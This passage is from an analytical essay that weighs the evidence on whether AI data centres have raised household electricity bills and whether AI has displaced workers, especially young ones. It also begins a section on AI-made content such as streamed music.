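Two of the three authors work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute, and utilities profit from growing demand. This is a good reason to check the result against independent work, but not to dismiss it. The paper reports the near-zero regression results beside the headline estimate, which makes the estimate easier to check.

Independent research partly supports it. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew tended to have smaller price increases. But Watten and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. High prices may drive away large customers, and low prices may attract them. Other factors also affect rates. Virginia's data centres use more than 20 per cent of its electricity, yet its rates rose by about the average. California added few data centres for its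 size, but its average price rose by nearly 40 per cent from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs.

### Utilities: a rise of 2 per cent

Utilities are a better unit for studying rates, because regulators usually approve one set of household rates for a utility's whole territory. In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) linked data centres that opened between 2010 and 2024 to the prices and investments of the utilities that served them. In the October 2026 revision, a data centre's arrival raised a utility's average rates by 2.7 per cent and its household rates by 2.1 per cent, or about $2.65 on a $126 bill.

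The effect was concentrated among investor-owned utilities, whose average rates rose by 5.6 per cent, and it was larger in states that buy power in competitive markets. Utilities also invested more, and their rate base grew. The rate base is the value of the equipment on which regulators let a utility earn a profit, so a company can gain from building more than it needs. Price effects were smaller where utilities made better use of their equipment, which is consistent with the second row of the fixed-cost table.

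As in the toy state, a rise at the utility level can occur alongside a fall at the state level, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap between the two studies. They also differ in period, method and measure of exposure, and the utility study examines a data centre's arrival while the state study examines the amount of capacity.

### Counties: the answer depends on the state

County studies also find increases, but utility territories often don't match county boundaries. Most counties have no electricity rate of their own, so researchers average the prices of the utilities that serve each county. If one utility serves 20 counties and a data centre in one of them raises the utility's rates, the average price rises in all 20.

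The May 2026 version of *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* compares changes in electricity prices from 1995 to 2020 across nearly 3,000 counties. Its instruments combine the growth of data centres abroad with a county's distance from fibre-optic cables and its 1980 share of the nation's urban college population. A 2.7-fold increase in data-centre revenue (one unit on the log scale) raised the price by 0.009. Comparing only counties in the same state reduced the estimate to 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002.

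The drop has two possible explanations. Data centres may have gone to states where prices were rising for other reasons, in which case the first estimate was wrong. Or they may have raised prices across whole states, in which case comparing counties within a state removes that effect from the estimate. The county data can't distinguish between the two. The instruments remained strong in the second comparison, so weak instruments don't explain the drop.

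The size of the first estimate is also unclear. The paper treats 0.009 as roughly 0.9 per cent. But it gives the average change in price over the 25 years as 0.038, and US electricity prices rose by far more than 3.8 per cent in that time. The paper replaces the logarithm with a formula that hardly alters very small numbers. If prices were entered in dollars per kWh, 0.038 means 3.8 cents per kWh and 0.009 means almost a cent, or about $8 a month for a household using 900 kWh.

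A later version of the paper, which uses a different instrument, again finds higher electricity prices, but they emerge later than the other effects.

Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* summarises another county study, by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, which compares changes in counties that did and didn't get a data centre. Electricity prices rose by about 5 per cent in the areas where Yue and Zeng could measure the effect cleanly, but those areas may not be typical. The design is also more vulnerable to selection bias than one with a good instrument.

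### ZIP codes: $2.09 that doesn't hold up

Residents usually want to know whether the data centre near them raised their own bill. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University tested this in *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). The study covers 22,834 ZIP-code areas and 2,277 data centres in 24 states from 2014 to 2024. Its data on electricity spending come from a Census Bureau household survey. The average bill was about $164 a month.

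| Comparison | Estimated change in monthly bill |
|---|---|
| ZIP codes with and without a data centre | +$2.09, borderline significance |
| The same, adjusted for household income | +$1.84, not significant |
| Only ZIP codes with similar bills beforehand | +$0.90, not significant |
| Utility territories, each counted equally | +$0.35, not significant |
| Utility territories, weighted by households | −$2.00, not significant |

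The $2.09 estimate isn't robust. Even if it were, it would be a poor measure of the total effect, because a utility normally spreads the cost of serving a data centre over its whole territory, including ZIP codes that the study counts as unexposed.

Garimella therefore looked for increases in other ZIP codes served by the same utility, but the estimate was negative. For 2014 to 2024, this counts against a simple version of the idea that increases spread across a utility's customers. It doesn't rule out an increase that also reaches neighbouring utilities, since the unexposed ZIP codes would then pay more too.

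### How a Virginia data centre raises a New Jersey bill

The clearest example of such an increase is in the PJM market. PJM holds auctions to buy enough capacity to cover the highest demand it forecasts, plus a reserve. In July 2024 the price for the year starting in June 2025 rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day in most of the region. For a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak, the new price works out at

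0.003 MW × $269.92 × 30 days = $24.29 a month

compared with $2.60 before. The difference, about $22, is 18 per cent of a $120 bill. The real increase in New Jersey was similar. Household bills there rose by 17 to 20 per cent on 1 June 2025, according to Garimella's *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?* (2026).

Little of the new demand was in New Jersey. Garimella's data include 50 data centres in the state and 552 in Virginia. But the two states share a capacity market, so forecast demand in Virginia raises the price that New Jersey utilities pay. Now compare two invented New Jersey households:

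| Household | Before June 2025 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a data centre | $122 | $144 | +$22 |
| Far from one | $120 | $142 | +$22 |
| Difference between the changes | | | $0 |

Difference-in-differences gives zero, although both bills rose sharply and data centres caused much of the rise. This is the missing intercept in practice.

Comparing New Jersey with Virginia might not help much either. The Virginia zone's capacity price was even higher, at $444.26, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. But a utility with its own power plants can supply itself instead of buying capacity, which partly shields its customers, according to Berkeley Lab slides posted by IPPSR, a Michigan State University institute. Virginia's main utility owns many of its plants, so a Virginia data centre may raise a New Jersey household's bill more than a Virginia household's. The same slides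 show that between July 2024 and July 2025, average retail prices rose by less than 5 per cent in some PJM states and by 19 per cent in the state with the largest increase.

### What the 63 per cent means

Monitoring Analytics calculated that data centres' demand, with everything else held fixed, added $9.33 billion to the cost of the 2025/26 auction, an increase of 174.3 per cent. That implies the auction would have cost $9.33 billion ÷ 1.743 = $5.35 billion without them. Adding the two gives $14.7 billion, which matches the total in PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). Data centres therefore account for

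9.33 ÷ 14.7 = 63 per cent

of the total cost. Garimella describes the 63 per cent as a share of the price increase, which is a mistake. The previous auction cost $2.2 billion, so the increase was $12.5 billion, and $9.33 billion is about 75 per cent of it. Even that figure may be a little high, because the data centres already running the year before may have accounted for part of the $2.2 billion.

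Even if data centres account for a large share of the price jump, other causes may account for a large share too. PJM also attributed the jump to tighter supply, changes to the market's rules and less capacity on offer. Suppose a market has 8 gigawatts to spare, and its price stays at $30 as long as at least 2 are left. Data centres add 5 gigawatts of demand and owners close 5 gigawatts of old plants, so the market is 2 short and the price jumps to $270. If either change had not happened, 3 gigawatts would have been left and the price would still be $30. Each change therefore accounts for the whole rise. The monitor's $9.33 billion is a reasonable answer to the question of what the auction would have cost without data centres, but it doesn't show that closures or rule changes caused only the remainder.

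Businesses, including the data centres themselves, also pay for capacity, so households do not bear all of the $9.33 billion. Much of the money goes to owners of existing plants, so it is largely a pecuniary externality.

Later auctions were just as expensive. The first two rows below use the figures above and Utility Dive's totals, and the last two use its reports on the December 2025 auction and the one after it. The data-centre figure for 2026/27 is the four-auction total minus the figures for the other three auctions.

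| Year of delivery | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The share fell because the cost without data centres nearly doubled, from $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion. The market would have become expensive anyway, but later.

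About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centres not yet built. Households will start paying these charges in June 2027, even if some of the data centres never open. A study that dates exposure from a data centre's opening will count the charges in the "before" period or miss them.

### Energy prices and a forecast for Texas

Data centres can raise the price of energy as well as the price of capacity. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, modelled which power plants run in each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost. They found that existing data centres had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 per cent nationwide, and by much more near the big clusters. If wholesale energy makes up a third of a household's bill, the average increase adds roughly 1 to 2 per cent to the bill.

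Data centre clusters raise nearby electricity prices partly through congestion, which occurs when full transmission lines force an area to use more expensive local plants. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* cites a University of Southern California study in which the first data centre at a point on the grid raised the congestion part of the local price by $2.30 per MWh in the first year. A household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $2 more each month if its utility passed on the full increase.

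But data centres are not to blame for every increase. In PJM, wholesale power cost 36 per cent more in the first five months of 2025 than a year earlier, and about 94 per cent of that rise was in energy costs. The higher capacity price had not yet taken effect, and total electricity use had grown by only 3.3 per cent.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled Texas in 2030. They assumed that developers build all 371 announced projects, totalling 38.9 gigawatts of demand, and that the grid adds plants and lines to serve them. Under 2023 weather, household costs from May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kWh. Wholesale prices accounted for 68 per cent of the increase and transmission charges for 32 per cent.

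If companies can build new gas plants beside the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents and the wholesale share to about half. With the weather of other years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Developers probably won't build everything they announce, but the cost doesn't shrink in proportion to demand. At a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents at the full amount.

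### Dividing the cost of the grid

When a utility builds a line, regulators decide who pays for it. Suppose an upgrade costs $48 million a year. The utility serves 400,000 households, which together use 1,000 megawatts at the peak and 500 megawatts on average. It also serves a data centre that uses a steady 300 megawatts.

| Rule | Data centre's share | Each household's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
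| Whoever needed the upgrade pays | 100% | $0 |
| By total electricity used | 37.5% | $6.25 |
| By use at the peak | 23% | $7.69 |
| By use at the peak, with the data centre switched off at that hour | 0% | $10.00 |

All four rules have some logic. Charging by peak use is common because peaks determine how much equipment the grid needs, but it favours customers with steady demand, especially those that can run on their own generators for a few hours. Zhou and colleagues tested an extreme case in which data centres paid no share of transmission costs, and the increase in household costs went from 1.64 to 1.87 cents per kWh.

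Billions of dollars depend on these rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) identified $4.3 billion of grid projects approved in 2024 in seven PJM states solely to connect data centres, and reported that ordinary customers were paying for them. This sum is separate from the $9.3 billion for capacity. The Union is an advocacy group that favours making data centres pay, but its figure comes from the utilities' own filings, so others can check it.

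Even an equal charge per kWh takes a larger share of a poor household's income. A $10 monthly charge is 0.48 per cent of an annual income of $25,000 and 0.15 per cent of one of $80,000. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reported a study that found lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost of AI data centres.

Regulators can reduce the risk. Watten and colleagues describe how Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new customers, which protect households if a data centre uses less power than its developer promised. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a White House pledge on protecting ratepayers. Minimum bills and long-term contracts can cover the cost of lines and plants built for one customer, but they don't lower a market price that everyone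 pays.

### Which claims survive

The studies differ in what they compare, so each leaves out something that another picks up:

| Study | What it compares | Data end | Household result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States in the same region | 2024 | Down 6%, or 3% on later data | Increases shared by the states in a region |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities with and without a data centre | 2024 | Up 2.1% | Market prices that rise for both groups |
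| *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (May 2026) | Counties | 2020 | Up, but not within states | Costs spread across a state, and the AI boom |
| Garimella | ZIP codes and utility territories | 2024 | Up $2.09 a month, not robust | Costs spread across a utility or a market |
| Monitoring Analytics | One auction, with and without data centres | Auction for 2025/26 | $9.3 billion a year, all customers | Savings from sharing fixed costs, and other parts of the bill |

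Delays weaken all four statistical studies. Utilities recover the cost of new lines slowly, through formal requests to regulators. Garimella found some signs of higher bills four or five years after a data centre opened, although these weren't clear at the utility level. The data end before the June 2025 capacity charge and include few of the very large sites that companies are now building for AI.

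Data centres did not cause most of the national rise in electricity bills. Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, which attributed 4 per cent of the increase in utility rates over five years to data centres. If that share applied to the 27 per cent rise from 2021 to 2025, data centres would have added about 1 percentage point. For industrial customers, the study attributed 15 per cent of the increase to data centres.

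The Post's article also says data centres raised average household prices by "just 2.1%" between 2010 and 2024, citing Meeks and colleagues. That figure is the effect on utilities that got a data centre, not a national average.

Data centres can lower bills, but only where the grid has room and they pay their share. This may have happened in many states before 2024. The 6 per cent figure is too fragile to use because it comes from one instrument and shrinks by half in the more recent data. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

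Little evidence supports the claim that a new data centre raises bills mainly for the people living beside it. The best estimates of this local effect are around $2 a month or less and can't be distinguished from zero. A resident who blames a nearby data centre for a $30 increase is probably wrong about that data centre, but may be right that data centres are part of the cause.

The best-supported claim is that data centres raised bills across much of the PJM region from June 2025. It is based on the auction's results and on a charge that appeared on bills on a known date. The calculation assumes that power companies would have offered the same plants at the same prices without data centres, which is unlikely over several years. With less demand, some owners would have closed plants, and capacity would have cost more than the monitor's $5.35 billion. The $9.3 billion is therefore best read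 as the effect on that one auction, and the lasting effect on household bills could be smaller.

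## Jobs: displaced workers and a steady unemployment rate

Work lost to AI is harder to see than a new charge on an electricity bill, partly because many of the people affected may never have been hired. US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

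That is about 5,000 a month, a small share of all layoffs. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) cites a count by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) of 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 to 2025. These are people whose employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. They average 206,000 a month, and the layoffs blamed on AI are about 2.4 per cent of that. A separate BLS survey of employers also includes people fired for other reasons, and its total has usually been well over a million a month in recent years. That would put AI's share below half of 1 per cent.

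### Why the layoff count is both too high and too low

Goldman counts a layoff only if a company announced it and named AI as the reason. The count leaves out jobs that firms don't refill when people leave and junior jobs that they never advertise. In separate modelling, Goldman estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, more than twice the count's monthly average.

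But an executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, has an obvious reason to cite AI instead. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) doubts that automation explains all of these layoffs, because there is little evidence that generative AI has raised workplace productivity. That argument is weak, because controlled experiments have found large gains on particular tasks, as Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) note in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The doubt is still reasonable, because a gain on a task doesn't prove that it caused a particular layoff.

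Some layoffs are hard to classify even when the company is honest about the reason. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that money for the roles being cut was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. If a firm dismisses 500 support staff to pay for AI chips, it has cut jobs because of AI, although no AI does their work. The workers' union would count these as jobs lost to AI, but an economist studying automation would not.

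Challenger's monthly figures suggest that the count of job cuts attributed to AI depends heavily on what companies choose to announce. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, a 97 per cent drop that a change in AI's usefulness does not explain.

Asking workers directly gives a far larger estimate of jobs lost to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Across the whole workforce, that would be about 5 million people, which is 24 times Goldman's count and two-thirds of the number BLS counted as displaced for any reason in three years. The survey estimate is almost certainly too high. Three per cent of the sample is only 38 people,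 and if one respondent in 40 wrongly blamed AI for an ordinary layoff or misread the question, that would account for 31 of them. Surveys of rare harms often have this problem, because people who weren't harmed so outnumber those who were that even a small share of them answering yes by mistake can greatly inflate the total.

### The smallest rise the official survey can detect

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, according to BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note*. BLS designs the survey so that, when unemployment is 6 per cent, a month-to-month change of about 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant at 90 per cent confidence. BLS may describe a smaller change as "changed little", even if the published rate has gone up.

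J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) gives the number of unemployed people in November as 6.9 million. At a rate of 4.0 per cent, the labour force is about 172.5 million, so the smallest detectable change is

172.5 million × 0.002 = 345,000 people

Sampling error is slightly smaller at 4 per cent unemployment, which would lower the threshold to roughly 285,000. Both thresholds exceed the total number of layoffs that Goldman counted in three and a half years.

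Most displaced people also find other work, so the number out of work at any moment is much smaller than the running total. It is roughly the number displaced each month multiplied by the average number of months they spend unemployed. If that average is six months:

| People displaced by AI each month | Extra people unemployed at any time | Rise in the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (Goldman's count) | 30,000 | 0.02 points |
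| 11,000 (Goldman's modelled drag, if each lost job leaves one person out of work) | 66,000 | 0.04 points |
| 57,500 | 345,000 | 0.20 points |

AI could therefore put well over 50,000 people a month out of work, or almost 700,000 a year, before the unemployment rate rose by 0.2 percentage points. Even that rise would build up over months, so no single monthly change would be statistically significant. Comparing figures a year or two apart would reveal it, but interest rates, immigration and retirement also move the rate over that time, and the survey can't separate their effects from AI's.

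*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November while the unemployment rate fell by 0.1 points. The rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If those 178,000 people had still been looking, it would have been 4.1 per cent, the same as in October. Some of them will have retired, and the figure does not link any of them to AI.

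### How researchers decide which jobs are exposed

Since the national rate is too blunt, most studies compare occupations that AI could affect more with those it could affect less. The usual scores come from *GPTs Are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They took lists of the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, a US government database, and had people and a language model judge each task. A task counts as directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It counts as half exposed if that would need extra software built around the chatbot. An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 of them directly exposed and 6 half exposed, would score

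(8 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 20 = 0.55

Researchers then rank the occupations by exposure and divide them into groups. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups. In November 2022, the most exposed group included 38.3 per cent of the workers in the report's sample, and the least exposed included 6.4 per cent.

An exposure score measures what a chatbot could do, and many people in high-scoring jobs barely use one. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed Danish occupations. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and also provided their own chatbot and training, those figures were 93 and 28 per cent. If AI cut an exposed occupation's employment by 10 per cent at the firms that use it, and those firms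 employed half the occupation's workers, employment in the occupation would fall by only 5 per cent.

How people use AI matters as well. The Stanford lab used data from the AI company Anthropic to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where users handed over a larger share of tasks, but had no clear relationship with collaborative use. The scores also don't account for demand. If AI makes software cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that firms need more programmers.

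### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence that AI has displaced workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six US workers. The economists compared employment in more and less exposed occupations for each age group since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In their summary of the August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

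It would be easy to read the 19 per cent as the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. In fact, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 per cent, and

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Part of the gap may come from counting the same people twice, as happens when a data centre hires workers away from the next county. Young people who would have become junior programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead, which lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones without putting anyone out of work. If young workers are distributed like the lab's whole sample, with 66 per cent in the two most exposed groups, then for every 100 young workers, the more exposed occupations lost about 7 jobs and the less exposed ones gained about 3. Those gains would offset nearly half of the loss, though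 perhaps with worse jobs.

This also explains why total employment barely registers the change. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the lab's sample. An 11 per cent fall in two-thirds of their jobs is about

0.074 × 0.66 × 0.11 = 0.5 per cent

of all employment, spread over more than three years. Across workers of all ages, even the most exposed occupations grew by 1.1 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent for the least exposed.

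Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing workers, so Goldman's count of announced layoffs leaves out nearly all of the adjustment. The people affected might miss it too. A graduate who sends eighty applications instead of thirty knows the search is going badly but can't know which vacancies are missing because of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of it predates the wide use of generative AI. In November 2025, they had reported a fall of 16 per cent after adjusting for whatever else was happening at each firm. With improved data, such estimates still point the same way but depend more on the choice of statistical model. This matters because that adjustment was the best defence against the objection that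 the firms employing exposed young people were simply doing badly for other reasons.

### Danish firms that did and didn't adopt chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard can compare workers who use AI with workers who don't, which the American payroll study can't. Statistics Denmark sent their late-2024 survey to 115,000 workers. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces responded, and the agency linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

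Chatbot users earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged use and 4 per cent more if it didn't. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT launched. With the gaps removed by difference-in-differences, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent two years after the launch. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't cut total hours or hire differently either.

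Denmark does have the decline in junior jobs. Early-career workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 per cent. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates leave room for a drop of at most about 0.33 points at those workplaces, which are 43 per cent of the total, so their adoption could explain no more than

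0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

That upper bound is nearly a quarter of the decline, though Humlum and Vestergaard call it a small fraction. The true figure could be zero.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI has already replaced junior staff, but it has gaps. Many people in the "unexposed" workplaces use chatbots anyway, which makes any effect harder to find. The worker survey covers only people who had jobs in these occupations in June 2024, so it leaves out anyone who failed to get one. The workplace records do include hiring, but the missing intercept is a problem here too. If all employers stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, the comparison would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes of this kind as a possible cause of the decline.

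They also argue that such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5 per cent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. That is reassuring about people with jobs, but it is little evidence about a 23-year-old who never got an interview.

By contrast, the Stanford lab reports that an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The study counted firms as adopters if their job adverts asked for generative AI skills. A firm that recruits AI specialists is probably reorganising its work around the technology, whereas a Danish office that encourages chatbots may just be helping its clerks draft emails faster. Both studies may be right about the firms they cover.

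### The whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. A standard way to measure this is to add up the changes in each occupation's share of all jobs, counting rises and falls alike, and halve the total. If programmers go from 10 to 8 per cent of workers and nurses from 20 to 22, the mix has changed by 2 per cent. In an article for Brookings, the researchers reported that the labour market was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to the Stanford lab's summary, the Budget Lab's 2026 work also found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, including in a follow-up that adjusted for other differences between occupations.

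The method would almost entirely miss the pattern in the payroll data. If a software firm stops hiring 23-year-olds and keeps more of its 40-year-olds, the number of programmers and the occupational mix stay the same.

Recent graduates are a better group to examine. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that their unemployment in June to August 2026 didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

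A result that is "not significant" does not establish that there was no rise, because the household survey reaches few recent graduates. If it reached 1,500 each summer and 8 per cent were unemployed, the standard error of each year's rate would be about 0.7 percentage points. The rate would then have to rise by about 2 points, a quarter of its level, before the difference between two summers could be distinguished from chance.

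### Interest rates, remote work and the hiring boom

ChatGPT's effects on jobs are hard to measure because of when it was released. Central banks were raising interest rates quickly in 2022, and many technology firms had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. Junior hiring at these firms would probably have slowed even without AI.

Swedish evidence supports the interest-rate explanation for the overall fall in vacancies. In a ProMarket article, researchers who used records of the country's full population and 4.6 million job adverts attribute the fall mainly to tighter monetary policy. They conclude that AI is changing whom firms hire but not reducing employment. Humlum and Vestergaard cite two 2026 papers that question AI's role in the decline of early-career jobs, one of them titled *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

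Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the American gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. They add that exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't just the end of a boom. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates.

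The timing is a good argument. Someone aged 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 by June 2026, so almost everyone hired during the boom has since left the age group, and the low figure reflects firms' recent hiring. The age pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because any hiring slowdown falls mainly on people who need to be hired, and most of them are young.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Jobs that someone can do at home on a laptop are often the ones a chatbot can help with, and employers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. The Stanford lab reports that in Lambert and Schindler (2026), exposure to remote work could explain the falling share of junior hires in AI-exposed jobs. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to whether people could do the job remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap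 they found remains after adjusting for remote work. These researchers used different data, and their disagreement is unresolved. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of AI-exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, but those findings don't establish the cause.

### One story that fits all the results

The main studies look contradictory only if they are all answering the same question:

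| Study | People | Outcome | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 | Employment in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% gap |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 exposed occupations | Earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users | December 2024 | No effect above 2% |
| Budget Lab at Yale | All US workers | Mix of occupations | About August 2025 | Broadly stable |
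| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates | Unemployment | August 2026 | No significant rise |

The payroll, unemployment, occupational and Danish results would all be correct if AI has led some American firms to hire fewer beginners and most of those beginners have found less exposed work. The payroll data would show a large gap, but graduate unemployment would hardly move. The occupational mix would hardly move either, because young people are such a small part of the workforce. Danish data that end in 2024 would miss anything that happened later.

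They would also be correct if remote work and high interest rates had caused most of the American gap. The main reason to think AI played some role is that the gap is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, but the evidence doesn't support attributing the full 19 per cent to AI.

A low unemployment rate during an expansion may also be a poor guide to unemployment in the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports a finding by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, automation and the recession will affect unemployment at the same time, making their effects even harder to separate.

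### States and towns

There is little regional evidence. The most useful study is by Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau, who used government records to compare combinations of state and industry. This helps because firms in the same state share much of the same economy. According to the Stanford lab, Tucker found that hiring of early-career workers fell in the combinations exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's launch, but that some of these trends may have begun earlier.

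As with electricity bills, a state figure can hide what happens in one town. If a call centre with 600 staff closes in a town with 20,000 workers, and none of them finds another job immediately, local unemployment rises by 3 percentage points. In a state with 3 million workers, the same closure adds 0.02 points, and nationally it adds 0.0003. The town's residents would still need the company's records to know whether AI had replaced the 600 staff or the work had moved to another country.

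### What happens after a layoff

People who lose a job can lose income for years. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei compared workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. Those from AI-exposed jobs took about a month longer to find a new job and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

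Mei saw the younger workers' faster recovery as encouraging for recent graduates. That is true for young people who lost a job. But the payroll studies suggest that the larger problem for this age group is getting hired, and a study of displaced workers excludes those who were never hired.

Official data show that job loss affects some workers more than others. Among all workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in the job, 72.9 per cent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57.3 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. Of those who lost full-time jobs and found full-time work again, 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey. These earnings figures leave out people who were still looking for work or had taken part-time jobs. If 65 of every 100 displaced workers returned to full-time work,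 about 32 of the original 100 would be earning at least as much as before.

Goldman's research on earlier technologies, with data going back to 1979, found that people displaced by technology had slower earnings growth than other displaced workers and a persistently higher risk of losing work again. Over ten years, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others. The comparison group had also lost their jobs, so the research measures only the extra harm of being displaced by technology. The full loss, compared with never losing the job, would be larger.

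Suppose the 208,000 people in Goldman's count lose an average of $10,000 a year, or $2.1 billion in total. If half of them are young urban graduates who lose half as much as the rest, the graduates lose about $6,700 each and the others about $13,300. Divided among the whole labour force, the total comes to $12 per person, which is too small to show up in any national earnings figure after rounding.

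## Information quality: what is produced, what is seen and what it does

Bills and payrolls can be measured in dollars and jobs, but information quality has no natural unit. People arguing about whether AI is making information worse therefore often switch between four quantities: how much AI-made material exists, how much of it people see, how often it is wrong, and how it changes their beliefs or behaviour. These can move in different directions. For example, one wrong answer at the top of a busy search page can mislead more people than a million false articles that nobody reads.

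### Half the uploads, 2 per cent of the plays

Music shows the gap between production and exposure most clearly, because the French streaming service Deezer has measured both. Its software looks for tracks made entirely by AI. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 of them a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone had faked the plays, typically to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are fake, real people account for

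2% × 0.15 = 0.3 per cent

of all plays. Which figure matters depends on who is asking:

| Who is asking | Figure that matters | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
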